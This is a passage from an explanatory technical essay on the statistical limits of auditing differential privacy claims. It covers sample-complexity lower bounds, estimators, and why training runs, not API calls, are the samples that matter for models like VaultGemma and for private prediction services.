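In all these constructions, the large ratio occurs at an output that hardly ever appears. Gorla and colleagues' histogram method works because its assumptions rule out such outputs. The outputs must lie in an interval of width W, and their probability density must be Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most C per unit of distance, with C below 2/W². The density is then at least 1/W − CW/2 everywhere, which is above zero. On an interval of width 1 with C = 1.58, the density never falls below 0.21, so any tenth of the interval receives at least 2.1% of the samples on average.

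The estimator divides the interval into equal bins, draws the same number of samples from each of the two inputs, and counts how many fall into each bin. It returns the logarithm of the largest ratio between the two counts in any bin, or reports failure if either input leaves a bin empty. The table gives the number of samples per input needed for an 80% chance that the estimate is within the stated error. The noise is Laplace, cut off at the ends of the interval.

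| True ε | Permitted error | Samples required by the theorem | Samples that sufficed in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 76,000 | about 260 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 8.7 million | about 26,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.9 million | about 4,000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 230 million | about 460,000 |
| 2 | 0.5 | no guarantee | about 16,000 |

At ε = 2 the density is too steep for the theorem to apply, but the estimator still worked. For Gaussian noise with the same cut-off and an error of 0.5, the theorem's formula gives about 86,000 samples at ε = 0.5 and 1.2 million at ε = 1.39. The journal version, *On Estimating the Strength of Differentially Private Mechanisms in a Black-Box Setting* (2025), reports that Gaussian noise, like Laplace noise, needs fewer samples in practice than the theorem requires.

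The smoothness assumption alone limits how large ε can be. It gives the density a ceiling of 1/W + CW/2 as well as a floor, and the ratio that ε measures cannot exceed the ceiling divided by the floor. For the Laplace mechanism with ε = 0.5, C is 0.63, the density lies between about 0.69 and 1.32, and ε cannot exceed 0.65. An auditor who trusts the assumption could answer 0.33 without drawing any samples and be within the permitted error of 0.5. Samples are useful only if the auditor wants a more precise answer than that.

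These figures are for one pair of inputs. To cover all pairs, Gorla and colleagues assume that the density also changes gradually as the input changes, and then test a grid of inputs. At ε = 1 the grid had 91 points and more than 8,000 pairs. A grid suits a mechanism that adds noise to one person's number, because the inputs form an interval. Whole datasets do not, and the journal version proves its guarantees only for mechanisms that randomise each person's value separately. The impossibility result covers both those mechanisms and ones that take a whole dataset as input.

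An earlier paper, *Statistical Quantification of Differential Privacy* (Askin, Kutta and Dette, 2022), gives confidence intervals for the pure ε of a black-box mechanism under a related smoothness condition. The intervals are valid in the limit of many samples, but Gorla and colleagues point out that the theorem does not give the number of samples needed for a given precision. *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting* (Askin, Dette and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, proposes methods for assessing the whole trade-off function instead. A very rare output hardly changes that function, even if its probability ratio is extreme.

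### Are the counterexamples artificial?

Nobody would deliberately build a mechanism just to print one symbol with probability e^(−40), and real mistakes are often easy to spot. Gilbert and McMillan say that Ding and colleagues' search for counterexamples gave promising results for non-adversarial settings, where a mechanism breaks its guarantee frequently.

Rare violations also arise without malice. Suppose a developer adds Gaussian noise with μ = 0.1 and mistakenly claims pure privacy with ε = 1. The claim is false because the ratio between two Gaussian densities grows without limit in the tails. The ratio first exceeds the claimed bound of e about ten standard deviations out, where an output lands roughly once in 10²³ runs, so no auditor will ever see a violation. This error also doesn't matter to anyone whose data the mechanism uses, which is a good reason to prefer a definition with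 a small δ.

The argument in Proposition 15 also applies beyond the two-output example. Any mechanism that passes an audit can be changed so that, with probability e^(−A), it outputs on D something it never outputs on D′. For a training program, this output could be a model with the differing record written into its weights. If the audit uses far fewer than e^A runs, the altered mechanism passes almost as often as the original. So every mechanism that satisfies pure differential privacy and leaves some output unused has versions that violate it but that no practical audit can tell apart from the original.

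Checking the smoothness assumption from samples has the same problem. Gorla and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could lie about smoothness as well as ε. If their estimate contradicts the claim, the provider lied about one or the other. If it agrees, the provider may be honest or may have lied without the estimator detecting it. They therefore propose comparing the counts in neighbouring bins, since a smooth density cannot change much between them. In their experiments, this check missed the lie when the true C was close to the claimed one. It would also miss a spike of probability e^(−20), which adds an average of one sample to a bin for about every 485 million samples drawn.

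The objection therefore helps only an auditor who has a reason besides the samples to trust the mechanism's form, such as having read the code that draws the noise. Theorem 10 doesn't settle whether VaultGemma's claim can be tested, because that claim has a δ above zero. No model trained with Gaussian noise in the standard way comes with a pure guarantee, since the standard proof cannot give one at any finite ε.

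## What testing approximate differential privacy costs

A δ above zero allows the ε bound to fail on outputs too rare for an auditor to find. In the previous section, the far mechanism with ε = 1 and A = 20 had a true pure ε of 19, but it also satisfies approximate differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. An auditor who tolerates an error of 10⁻⁹ in δ can therefore accept it. If the auditor tolerates an error of α in δ, a finite number of runs is enough to test any mechanism with a finite number N of possible outputs, and the number of runs depends on N and α.

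### Why a positive δ makes testing finite

Two mechanisms that behave almost identically can have very different values of pure ε, but at any fixed ε their values of δ must be close. Gilbert and McMillan prove this in their Lemma 11. Suppose a mechanism with output distributions P₀ on D and P₁ on D′ is (ε, δ)-differentially private. Let a second mechanism have distributions Q₀ and Q₁, each within total variation distance η of its counterpart. Then for every set S of outputs,

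Q₀(S) ≤ P₀(S) + η ≤ e^ε · P₁(S) + δ + η ≤ e^ε · Q₁(S) + δ + (1 + e^ε)η.

The same argument works with the datasets swapped, so the second mechanism's δ is at most (1 + e^ε)η larger.

An auditor can therefore test by brute force, estimating both output distributions from samples and computing δ from the estimates. For a distribution over N possible outputs estimated from r samples, the best estimator's worst-case expected error in total variation is about √((N − 1)/(2πr)), as Ueno and Wolfer (2026) recount in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Hockey-stick Divergence*. With N = 1,000 and ε = 1, about 880,000 runs on each dataset are enough to bring the expected error in δ down to 0.05.

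### What precision in δ costs

An error of 0.05 is far too large to check a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. Gilbert and McMillan prove in Theorem 12 that the number of runs must grow at least as fast as 1/α². The proof again compares a private mechanism with one that is far from private, each with two outputs, ψ and ω.

The theorem requires e^ε/2 + δ + α to be less than 1. This limits it to ε below ln 2, about 0.69, and so excludes VaultGemma's ε of 2. The printed example also breaks the privacy bound in one direction. At ε = 0.5 and a tiny δ, its supposedly private mechanism gives ω with probability 0.5 on D and 0.18 on D′. That is a ratio of 2.8, and the bound allows only 1.65. Making ψ rarer on D repairs both problems:

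| | Probability of ψ on D | Probability of ψ on D′ |
|---|---|---|
| Private mechanism | e^(−ε)/2 | 1/2 + δ |
| Far mechanism | e^(−ε)/2 | 1/2 + δ + α |

This version works for every ε above zero, as long as δ is at most (1 − e^(−ε))/2 and δ + α is below 1/2.

1. On D′, the private mechanism prints ψ with a probability exactly δ above e^ε times its probability on D. The far mechanism exceeds that limit by δ + α, and the slightest further increase makes it α-far.
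2. The mechanisms behave identically on D, so only the runs on D′ help to tell them apart. For small δ and α, the Kullback–Leibler divergence K between them is about 2α² per run.
3. The inequality r ≥ 2/(9K), from the proof for pure privacy, gives r ≥ 1/(9α²).

The best test counts how often ψ appears on D′. In r runs, the far mechanism produces about rα extra ψs, but chance moves the count by about √r/2. Both error probabilities fall to one third when r is about 0.19/α².

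An auditor needs far fewer runs to see a leak that happens with probability α. As with the program that occasionally printed a record, about 1.1/α runs give the auditor a 2/3 chance of catching it.

| α | Runs to see a leak of probability α | Runs to detect a shift of α in a near-even coin |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 110 | 1,900 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 11,000 | 19 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 million | 190 billion |
| 10⁻⁸ | 110 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ |

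The number of runs needed depends on how often a private mechanism would produce the output anyway. If it would never produce the output, a single appearance reveals the violation, but a small excess of a common output is hard to distinguish from random variation. When a private mechanism produces the output with probability p, detecting an excess of α takes about 0.74 · p(1 − p)/α² runs. This number is largest at p = 1/2 and falls to the order of 1/α when p is about as small as α.

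The violations that take the most runs to find are nearly harmless. The far mechanism in the table of probabilities satisfies the claimed δ if ε rises by about 2α, which is a rise from 1 to 1.000002 when α = 10⁻⁶. It counts as far only because Gilbert and McMillan hold ε fixed and measure the whole violation in δ. An auditor who also tolerated an error of 0.1 in ε could accept it. With two outputs and an α no smaller than δ, finding the violations that still exceeded this tolerance would take on the order of 1/α runs, because the probability of the violating output would have to exceed its background by a constant factor.

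Ueno and Wolfer find a similar effect when the task is to learn a single distribution. They measure error by hockey-stick divergence, which δ limits and which ignores any underestimate smaller than a factor of e^ε. At ε = 1, their upper bound on the error after r samples shrinks like e^(−0.54r/N), so about 34N samples bring the bound down to 10⁻⁸. Reaching the same precision in total variation would take on the order of N · 10¹⁶ samples. Their result does not reduce the number of samples needed to find δ between two unknown distributions.

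Gilbert and McMillan take δ ≈ 10⁻⁸ as typical, and a useful α should be no larger than δ. By their bound, the test then requires on the order of 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ runs, even for a mechanism that outputs only yes or no.

### What a large number of outputs costs

A leak is hard to spot when the auditor cannot tell which outputs could have come only from D. This happens when a mechanism has so many possible outputs that it almost never repeats one. For this case, the second half of Theorem 12 gives a lower bound of N^(1−o(1)) runs, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as N grows.

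The idea comes from *Testing Symmetric Properties of Distributions* (Valiant, 2008). A property is symmetric if renaming the outputs leaves it unchanged. δ is symmetric as long as the outputs are renamed the same way on both datasets. To test a symmetric property, the auditor can ignore the names and keep only the collisions, meaning how many outputs appeared once, how many twice, and so on. For outputs with probabilities well below 1/k, the pattern of collisions in k samples depends almost entirely on the moments of the distribution (the sums of the squares, cubes and higher powers of its probabilities).

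Valiant then shows how to make the moments of two distributions match. Moving a little probability onto a few somewhat more frequent outputs produces so many extra collisions that they far outnumber the original ones. This barely changes the property's value, provided that small changes to a distribution have only a small effect on the property. By Lemma 11, δ meets this second condition. A tester that takes about k samples therefore gets no useful information about outputs much rarer than 1/k, even if those outputs together hold most of the probability.

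Valiant's thesis of the same name and year separates the effects of the two conditions. Suppose a property holds for the uniform distribution on N outputs but not for the uniform distribution on half of them. If the auditor knows in advance which half, a few samples are enough to test for the property. If the property is symmetric, it could be any half, so the auditor needs to see repeated outputs, which takes about √N samples. If small changes to the distribution also have little effect on the property, the number rises to N^(1−o(1)).

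Gilbert and McMillan apply this to a mechanism that gives one third of its outputs a total probability a on D, and gives a different third the same total on D′. The remaining third has probability 1 − a on both. They print the δ of this mechanism as at least 2a, but it is exactly a, because the outputs that only D can produce have total probability a. The argument survives with other constants. Setting a = 2δ + α and dividing by 1 + e^ε, where the printed proof multiplies by it, gives

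r ≥ N · δ / [3000 · (1 + e^ε) · (2δ + α) · 2^(4√(log₂ N))].

The last factor and the 1,000 inside this constant come from Valiant's theorem for single distributions. The theorem for pairs may have a different constant. The last factor grows more slowly than any power of N, so it is included in the o(1), but it is very large at ordinary values of N. At N = 65,536 it equals N, so the two cancel.

Another of Valiant's results gives a better bound for moderate N. He compares two pairs of distributions, the first of which is identical. The distributions in the second pair agree on N^(2/3) fairly common outputs, which hold half the probability, and put the other half on rare outputs that do not overlap. The common outputs produce so many collisions that the auditor cannot tell whether any come from rare outputs. His proof shows that no symmetric test separates the two pairs with N^(2/3)/800 samples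 from each distribution. The first pair is perfectly private, and the second has a δ of 1/2 at every ε, so the bound applies to any tester for approximate differential privacy with δ + α below 1/2. The table compares the two bounds for ε = 1 and α = δ.

| Possible outputs N | Runs per dataset from the N^(1−o(1)) bound | Runs per dataset from the N^(2/3) bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | below 1 | 13 |
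| 10¹² | below 1 | 125,000 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 130,000 | 8.7 billion |
| 2²⁵⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁵³ | 3.0 × 10⁴⁸ |

With these constants, the N^(1−o(1)) bound becomes stronger than the N^(2/3) bound only at about 2¹⁷⁵ outputs. Unlike the N^(2/3) bound, it also weakens when α is much larger than δ. A mechanism that returns one 64-bit number can already have 2⁶⁴ outputs, so an auditor who assumes nothing about it needs at least 8.7 billion runs on each dataset to detect even a gross violation, with a δ of one half.

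### Testers that come close to the limits

Gilbert and McMillan's own tester, in their Theorem 14, is short. The auditor runs the mechanism about r times on each dataset and counts how often each output i appears, x_i times on D and y_i times on D′. The estimate of δ is

z = (1/r) · Σ max{0, x_i − e^ε · y_i},

and the tester accepts if z is below δ + α. For a proximity parameter of 2α, r has to be of order N(1 + e^(2ε))/α².

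The number of runs includes the factor N because the estimate is biased upwards. Suppose a perfectly private mechanism picks uniformly from a million outputs, and the auditor runs it 1,000 times on each dataset. Almost every output on D appears once there and never on D′, so z is close to 1 although the true δ is zero. The maximum discards chance shortfalls, so they cannot offset the chance excesses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this bias is at most √(N(1 + e^(2ε))/r), and the stated number of runs, with its constant 4, reduces that bound to α/2.

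With N = 1,000, ε = 1 and a proximity parameter α of 0.02, the formula gives 340 million runs, while the lower bound of 0.19/α² is about 470. The number of runs the tester needs grows like N when α is fixed and like 1/α² when N is fixed, which matches the lower bounds in each variable separately. But when both vary, it grows with the product of N and 1/α², while the lower bound in Theorem 12 grows only with the larger of the two.

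Liu and Oh (2019), in *Minimax Rates of Estimating Approximate Differential Privacy*, show that the number of samples r an auditor needs to estimate δ grows almost in proportion to e^ε · N, where N is the number of possible outputs. They first tighten the analysis of the simple counting estimate, showing that its mean squared error is of order e^ε · N/r once r is at least e^ε · N. The earlier analysis had a factor of e^(2ε) instead of e^ε. They then construct an estimator with an error of order e^ε · N/(r ln r) and prove that no estimator can improve on that rate in the worst case.

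Their estimator treats outputs whose two probabilities lie close to the limit p = e^ε q separately, because the kink in max{0, p − e^ε q} there causes most of the bias. It uses one part of the sample to identify these outputs. It then replaces the kinked function with a polynomial of degree about ln r, because a polynomial can be estimated from counts without bias. A higher degree follows the kink more closely but makes the estimate noisier. For all other outputs, the simple counts are good enough.

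With r runs, the polynomial estimate is about as accurate as the counting estimate with r ln r runs. If the counting estimate needs a billion runs, the polynomial estimate needs about 56 million, ignoring constant factors. Liu and Oh prove this saving for cases where N grows with the number of runs, so that r may be much larger than N but no larger than some fixed power of it. When N is fixed and the number of runs grows, the counting estimate's error already shrinks at the best possible rate, so the polynomial estimate offers no such saving for a two-output mechanism with a tiny δ.

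Liu and Oh tried the estimator on real designs with about 100,000 samples. One was a histogram whose programmer had inverted the noise scale. Its claimed ε was 0.5, but the estimates were consistent with ε = 2. Another was a faulty version of the sparse vector technique, which reports whether each of a series of noisy answers exceeds a noisy threshold. Its claimed ε was also 0.5, but the estimates were between 0.8 and 0.9, and the correct theoretical value is 0.875. In both cases, a person had chosen the pair of datasets by rules of thumb.

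Auditors keep finding ways to catch errors of this kind with fewer samples. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) compares samples from the two datasets using a smoothed version of the hockey-stick divergence. On six mechanisms known to violate their claims, the test caught violations more often than a hockey-stick test from DP-Auditorium, a software library for auditing. It also used far fewer samples than the library's test, which had needed hundreds of thousands for some of the mechanisms. These violations are ordinary programming and design errors, so catching them does not contradict the lower bounds, which apply to the worst mechanism an owner could build. Gilbert and McMillan also show that a full description of the output distributions, even an untrusted one, reduces the dependence on N to √N.

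### Outputs without a limit

The lower bounds grow with N, so an auditor who cannot limit N should expect no guarantee. Shi and Ma's impossibility result (Theorem 2) makes this precise for mechanisms that output real numbers. If an auditor wrongly rejects mechanisms that meet the claimed trade-off function at most 5% of the time, then for any weaker trade-off function that still guarantees some privacy, there is a mechanism that violates the weaker function but passes with a probability of at least 95%, or arbitrarily close to 95%. This holds for any number of runs the auditor fixes in advance.

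The proof hides the second dataset's outputs in a random comb.

1. On D, the mechanism outputs a number spread uniformly between 0 and 1. A perfectly private mechanism does the same on D′.
2. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into m² equal pieces and choose m of them at random. The far mechanism, when run on D′, outputs a uniform number from the chosen pieces only.
3. Anyone who knows the chosen pieces can guess "D′" whenever an output falls in one of them. This guess is always right on D′ and wrong on D only with probability 1/m.
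4. The auditor does not know them. As long as no two of the r outputs on D′ fall in the same piece, their distribution, averaged over all possible choices of pieces, is exactly that of r uniform numbers. Two outputs share a piece with a probability of only about r²/(2m).
5. On average over the choices, the auditor therefore accepts the far mechanism almost as often as the private one. At least one choice does as well as the average, and the adversary can make m as large as needed.

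With 1,000 runs and m = 10⁸, the average acceptance rates differ by at most about half a percentage point. At ε = 2, the far mechanism has a δ of 0.99999993.

Computers print numbers with finitely many digits, so N is always finite. The test is still impractical, because by the lower bounds in the table, an auditor would need billions of runs for a single 64-bit number.

### What an assumption about order is worth

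The ordering assumption that lets Shi and Ma avoid their own theorem is a monotone likelihood ratio, meaning that the ratio between the two output densities only rises, or only falls, as the output increases. A comb breaks this assumption because its ratio jumps up and down at every tooth. Shi and Ma's auditor sorts the outputs from both datasets and checks at each cut-off whether the two error rates fall below the claimed trade-off function by more than a safety margin.

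Only the guarantee of catching violations depends on the assumption. The probability of a false alarm is at most the chosen level whatever the distributions are, so a rejection stands even if the assumption is wrong. The same asymmetry appears when Shi and Ma estimate the trade-off function from scratch. They can always draw a curve that lies above the true function with high confidence, which puts an upper limit on how private the mechanism is. They need the monotone ratio to draw a useful curve below the true function, which would put a lower limit on how private it is.

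Even with the assumption, the test misses small violations. At a 5% false alarm rate, the safety margin is √(ln(80r)/(2r)), or 0.026 for 10,000 runs and 0.003 for a million. Shi and Ma also give an example where no fixed number of runs is enough. The output is uniform between 0 and 1 on D, and between 0 and 1 − ζ on D′. The ratio is monotone, yet an output above 1 − ζ can only come from D. If ζ is small enough, the sample contains no such output. Their guarantee therefore excludes the end of the curve where these outputs matter.

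The assumption suits a mechanism that adds noise to one number. The weights of a neural network have no natural order, so an auditor would have to reduce each trained model to a single score, such as its error on a canary. If the score violates differential privacy, the post-processing rule implies that the model does too. But the test can't detect a leak that doesn't change the score, no matter how many runs the auditor makes.

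### Estimating the whole trade-off curve

The trade-off function methods of Askin and colleagues replace the assumption about order with the assumption that the densities are continuous and that the auditor can estimate them more accurately with more samples. Their estimator smooths the samples from each dataset into a density. For each output, it compares the ratio of the two estimated densities with a threshold, adding a little random noise to the threshold because exact ties are hard to detect from estimates. Varying the threshold traces out the whole trade-off function. Askin and colleagues prove that the largest error on the curve goes to zero as the number of samples grows.

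To audit a claim, the auditor looks for the point where the claimed curve lies furthest above the estimated one. The auditor then measures the two error rates at that point on fresh samples, using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new output the majority label among the most similar earlier outputs. The auditor draws a square around the measured point to allow for statistical error and reports a violation only if the whole square lies below the claimed curve. In the limit of many samples, false alarms stay below the chosen rate and the auditor catches every violation, provided the true curve is strictly convex.

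In one experiment, a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1 was falsely claimed to have μ = 0.5, a large error because the two curves are up to 0.20 apart. In another, a tiny version of DP-SGD trained one parameter on ten records for ten steps but was claimed to have the privacy of five steps. Askin and colleagues trained the classifier on 1 million, 10 million and 100 million samples. They found that small samples could miss violations, especially when the claimed and true curves were close, because the square is larger with fewer samples. By their formula, for one-number outputs at 95% confidence, it extends about 0.07 in each direction with a million samples and 0.007 with 100 million. The known bound on a constant in the formula grows exponentially with the number of coordinates in the output. Estimating the curve alone takes much less computation, and a laptop did it from 100,000 samples in 26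 to 61 seconds.

These guarantees are consistent with Shi and Ma's theorem, even though a comb with slightly rounded teeth has a continuous density, because the two results put the choices in a different order. Askin and colleagues fix the mechanism first and then let the number of samples grow, so the smoothed density eventually resolves the teeth of any given comb. Shi and Ma fix the number of samples first and then let an adversary choose a comb too fine for that many samples to resolve. A developer looking for bugs in their own code is testing a fixed mechanism. But an outsider checking a company that may want to mislead them faces Shi and Ma's adversary, and can't use an asymptotic guarantee to decide when to stop sampling.

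### From one pair of datasets to all of them

All these figures are for testing a single pair of neighbouring datasets, and an auditor without further information cannot know which pair is worst.

Gilbert and McMillan therefore consider a weaker guarantee, random differential privacy, which assumes that people's records come from a known distribution. Drawing a dataset from this distribution and replacing one record with a fresh draw gives a pair of datasets. The mechanism must satisfy the (ε, δ) bound for this pair with probability at least 1 − γ, so a share γ of the pairs may have no protection.

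Their Theorem 7 turns any tester for one pair into a tester for this guarantee. The auditor draws many random pairs, tests each one several times, takes the majority verdict for each, and rejects the mechanism if the share of failing pairs is clearly above γ. If the auditor tolerates an error of about γ in that share, the test takes on the order of r · log(1/γ)/γ runs, where r is the number of runs needed for one pair. At γ = 0.01, this is roughly 500 times as many runs as a single pair needs. The auditor must also know the data distribution to within the same tolerance.

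The corresponding lower bound, Theorem 8, is much smaller. It shows that auditors who choose all their datasets in advance need at least on the order of r or 1/γ runs, whichever is larger. Judging one pair takes r runs, and drawing enough pairs to find a bad one takes about 1/γ. Gilbert and McMillan conjecture that these two requirements multiply, giving r/γ, because finding a bad pair is of no use without enough runs to recognise it. If they are right, their conversion is optimal up to the logarithm. For r = 1 million and γ = 0.01, the proved bound is on the order of a million runs and the conjectured one is on the order of 100 million.

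Gilbert and McMillan consider random privacy with a δ above zero the only version that can be tested efficiently without information about the mechanism, and then only if neither δ nor γ is very small. The exempted pairs are a serious weakness. Suppose one patient in 200 has a rare disease, and a hospital's program publishes the full record of every such patient and nothing about anyone else. Replacing one random patient with another involves someone with the disease just under 1% of the time, and in every other case the output does not change. The program therefore satisfies random differential privacy with ε = 0, δ = 0 and γ = 0.01.

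## What counts as a query for a trained model or an API

Gilbert and McMillan's lower bounds are on the number of runs of the mechanism. For DP-SGD, each run is a complete training run, so a customer who sends a million prompts to a finished model is still examining a single output of the mechanism.

### One model is one sample

To query VaultGemma's training program once, an auditor would have to give Google a dataset, have the program train on it with fresh batches and noise, and collect the weights. According to *VaultGemma*, the run behind the released model used 2,048 of Google's TPU chips. Its 100,000 steps covered about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through the corpus. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, the run took about 3 × 10²³ operations. To compare results, the auditor would need at least one more run, on the same dataset with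 one sequence blanked out.

API calls cannot replace these runs. Suppose the released model gives some word a probability of 0.3 after a certain prompt. A million sampled answers would measure that probability to within about 0.001, but if Google trained again on the same data, it might be 0.35. The guarantee concerns the distribution of results across training runs, and API calls measure only one of those results.

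Under VaultGemma's stated ε and δ, anyone guessing whether a particular sequence was in the training data, with equal false positive and false negative rates, must be wrong at least 12% of the time. By the post-processing rule, this minimum error rate is the same after one API call or a billion. If the true trade-off curve is Gaussian with μ = 0.33, the minimum is 43%.

Very different training programs can produce the same model. A program that ignores its data and always outputs the same weights is perfectly private, but a program that trains without noise could happen to arrive at those weights too. Similarly, if a bug switches off the noise in one run out of a thousand, the privacy guarantee is false. Yet 99.9% of the time the developer releases a properly trained model, and no examination of that model could reveal the bug.

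### Repeated runs spend privacy

If an auditor asks for many training runs on real people's data, the privacy guarantee weakens, because the privacy loss from each release adds up. Google built its newest system for training Gboard, the Android keyboard, to prevent such repeated releases. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, give the example of a training program that publishes a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. A replacement machine can restart only from a state saved in rounds 200 to 205. From an older state, it could publish a second noisy version of an earlier result, and the two versions together would reveal more than one alone.

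An auditor can avoid this problem by using invented or public data, which nobody needs to protect. The test then shows how the program treats that data, so a dishonest developer could write a program that detects test data and behaves well only on it.

### The bounds in training runs and API calls

The table applies the earlier figures to real values of δ, with α = δ. The last column covers a leak that a private mechanism would never produce.

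| δ | Runs per dataset, 1/α² | Time at one run per second | Runs to see a leak of probability α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10¹⁰ | 320 years | 110,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10¹⁶ | 320 million years | 110 million |
| 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (VaultGemma) | 8.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.6 trillion years | 10 billion |

Useful language models take longer than a second to train. Daly and colleagues report three weeks for a Gboard model, and at that speed 10¹⁰ runs would take 580 years even with a million running at once. The last column is the fairer measure, since the violations that require 1/α² runs to detect are nearly harmless. Testing VaultGemma is still infeasible by that measure, because ten billion training runs would take about 3 × 10³³ operations.

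If each API call were a fresh sample of the mechanism, the first row would be feasible, since 10¹⁰ calls take about four months at a thousand calls per second. The second row would take 320,000 years at the same rate.

### When the output is a full set of weights

The other lower bound grows with N, the number of possible outputs. A model with a billion 16-bit weights has 2^(16 billion) possible outputs, so the bound of N^(2/3)/800 runs has about 3.2 billion digits. The N^(1−o(1)) bound, which was useless for small N, is stronger here. Its correction factor removes only about 500,000 of the 16 billion bits, so it has about 4.8 billion digits.

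These numbers apply to an auditor who must catch every possible violation, including deliberate ones. For example, a developer could write a training program that, after training, overwrites the least significant bit of each of 256 weights. The program sets the first 128 bits at random. It sets the other 128 to an encrypted copy of the first 128, made with a secret key, if Alice's record is in the data, and to more random bits if it is not.

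Anyone with the key can tell from one copy of the weights whether Alice's record was in the training data, so the true δ is almost 1 at ε = 2. Without the key, an auditor sees 256 random-looking bits either way and would have to break the cipher to find the difference. The model works as well as before. The difference is even harder to detect with only API access, because such tiny changes to the weights hardly affect the model's answers.

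### Reducing a model to one score

Auditors of trained models avoid the problem of N by throwing most of the output away. Annamalai and colleagues explain that a mechanism's outputs can be of any type, so the auditor usually runs a privacy attack on each output and works with the results. For a trained model, the procedure might be:

1. Choose a dataset and a canary.
2. Train several hundred models with the canary and several hundred without it.
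3. Compute each model's error on the canary, and record whether it is below a threshold chosen beforehand.
4. Compare the share of low errors in the two groups.

Each model now contributes one bit, so N is 2. Suppose 375 of 500 models trained with the canary have a low error, compared with 25 of 500 trained without it. At 95% confidence, the true share is at least 0.71 with the canary and at most 0.073 without it. The audited ε is ln(0.71/0.073), or about 2.3, which refutes a claimed ε of 2. This audit uses 1,000 training runs, whereas the bound for full weights was a number with 4.8 billion digits.

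By the post-processing rule, a violation in the score refutes the claim, but finding no violation does not confirm it. In the encrypted-bits example, the error on Alice's record can have the same distribution whether or not she was in the data. The audit would then give a value near zero even though the mechanism provides almost no privacy.

The loss of information comes from the choice of score. In principle, one bit is enough to measure δ at a given ε for a given pair of datasets, D and D′. The auditor would record a 1 if the weights are more than e^ε times as likely under D as under D′. The probability of a 1 on D, minus e^ε times its probability on D′, is exactly δ in that direction. But nobody can compute those likelihoods for a neural network, so auditors use the error on a canary instead, and they can't tell from the scores how much leakage this misses.

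### When API calls do sample the mechanism

An API call is a sample of a mechanism if the provider adds noise to each answer. In private prediction, the provider trains ordinary models and adds the noise when a customer asks a question. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation (2026)* argues for protecting outputs because DP-SGD defends against someone who holds the weights, while a deployed language model exposes only its answers.

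Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Private Prediction*, were the first to audit such systems. The best known, PATE, works in four steps:

1. Split the training data at random into, say, 250 parts.
2. Train a separate model, called a teacher, on each part.
3. For each question, let every teacher vote for a label, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each label's count.
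4. Return the label with the highest noisy count.

Changing one record affects one teacher, so at most one vote changes. Suppose the teachers split 130 to 120 between two labels and σ is 40. The service returns the first label 57.0% of the time. If one vote changes to make the split 129 to 121, it returns that label 55.6% of the time. A caller can detect this difference only by asking the same question many times.

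Chadha and colleagues needed about 10⁸ experiments per question to get a reasonable lower bound on the leakage. Each experiment required training at least 200 teachers, so the full audit would have taken at least about 20 billion training runs. Instead, they trained a limited number of teachers, estimated how often the teachers vote for each label, and simulated the votes from those estimates. This method audits the algorithm under an assumption about how votes vary, and it can't detect a fault in a running service.

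Strictly, one query of such a service is a whole session, because the guarantee covers the complete sequence of answers. With ten labels and 100 questions, a session has 10¹⁰⁰ possible outcomes. Chadha and colleagues audited each answer separately, which reduces the number of possible outcomes, N, to the number of labels, and then added up the results. Lower bounds on (ε, δ) cannot validly be added this way, so they measured Rényi divergence, which adds exactly for independent answers. To make their charts easier to read, they converted the totals to ε at δ = 10⁻⁶. They acknowledge that this conversion is not valid for lower bounds, so the plotted values are not, strictly speaking, audited values of ε.

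The measured leakage was highest when an attacker could repeat a chosen question. In PromptPATE, where each teacher is a language model with one private example in its prompt, the attacker could reliably flip a vote, and the measured leakage came close to the maximum. PATE leaked less because the random split of training data among teachers makes it hard to predict how any one teacher will vote. When the attacker planted a bad example but could ask only ordinary questions, the leakage from PATE was negligible.

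### Why a live service cannot allow enough calls

The noise protects each answer, but the protection weakens as answers accumulate. Moving one vote lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so each answer has a μ of at most √2/σ. By the square-root rule, the total reaches μ = 1 after σ²/2 answers. That is 200 answers at σ = 20 and 800 at σ = 40, the two ends of the range that Chadha and colleagues tested. A finer analysis allows more answers when the teachers agree, but an honest service that limits its total leakage this way could not answer the same contested question 10⁸ times.

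Providers can also store the answer to a question and return it whenever someone repeats the question, which Chadha and colleagues recommend as a way to limit leakage. This also stops the audit, since a million identical calls then return only one sample. Another option is to use the noisy answers to train a student model, which can answer any number of questions with no further privacy loss because calls to it are again post-processing.

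Even without these limits, an outside auditor who calls a live service gets output samples for only one dataset. The auditor also needs samples for a neighbouring dataset, which only the provider can set up.

Private in-context learning is easier to audit because the private data are examples placed in a language model's prompt. An auditor with a copy of the system can change the dataset between calls without training anything. In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) flip a coin before each run to decide whether to put a canary, such as a random hexadecimal string, into one of the examples. They then ask a question designed to make the model reveal the canary, and guess from the output whether it was there. The measured leakage rose with the claimed ε.

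Choi and colleagues' method needs no access to the language model's internals. For the differentially private systems, however, they read the result right after the noisy aggregation step, whereas a customer would see only the final answer. The number of runs also limits what such an audit can show. They used 100 trials per attack when looking for the best combination of canary and question. If 50 trials included the canary and 50 did not, an attack that was never wrong would show only that ε is at least about 2.6, at 95% confidence.

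*SnapAudit (2025)* reaches an ε of about 8.6 with 50,000 model calls. It saves calls by simulating from a stored set of the model's answers, which works because the answers hardly vary when the model always picks the most likely word. This simulation suits a developer checking a design, but an outsider would still have to trust that the live service adds the noise the simulation assumes.

### VaultGemma's claim

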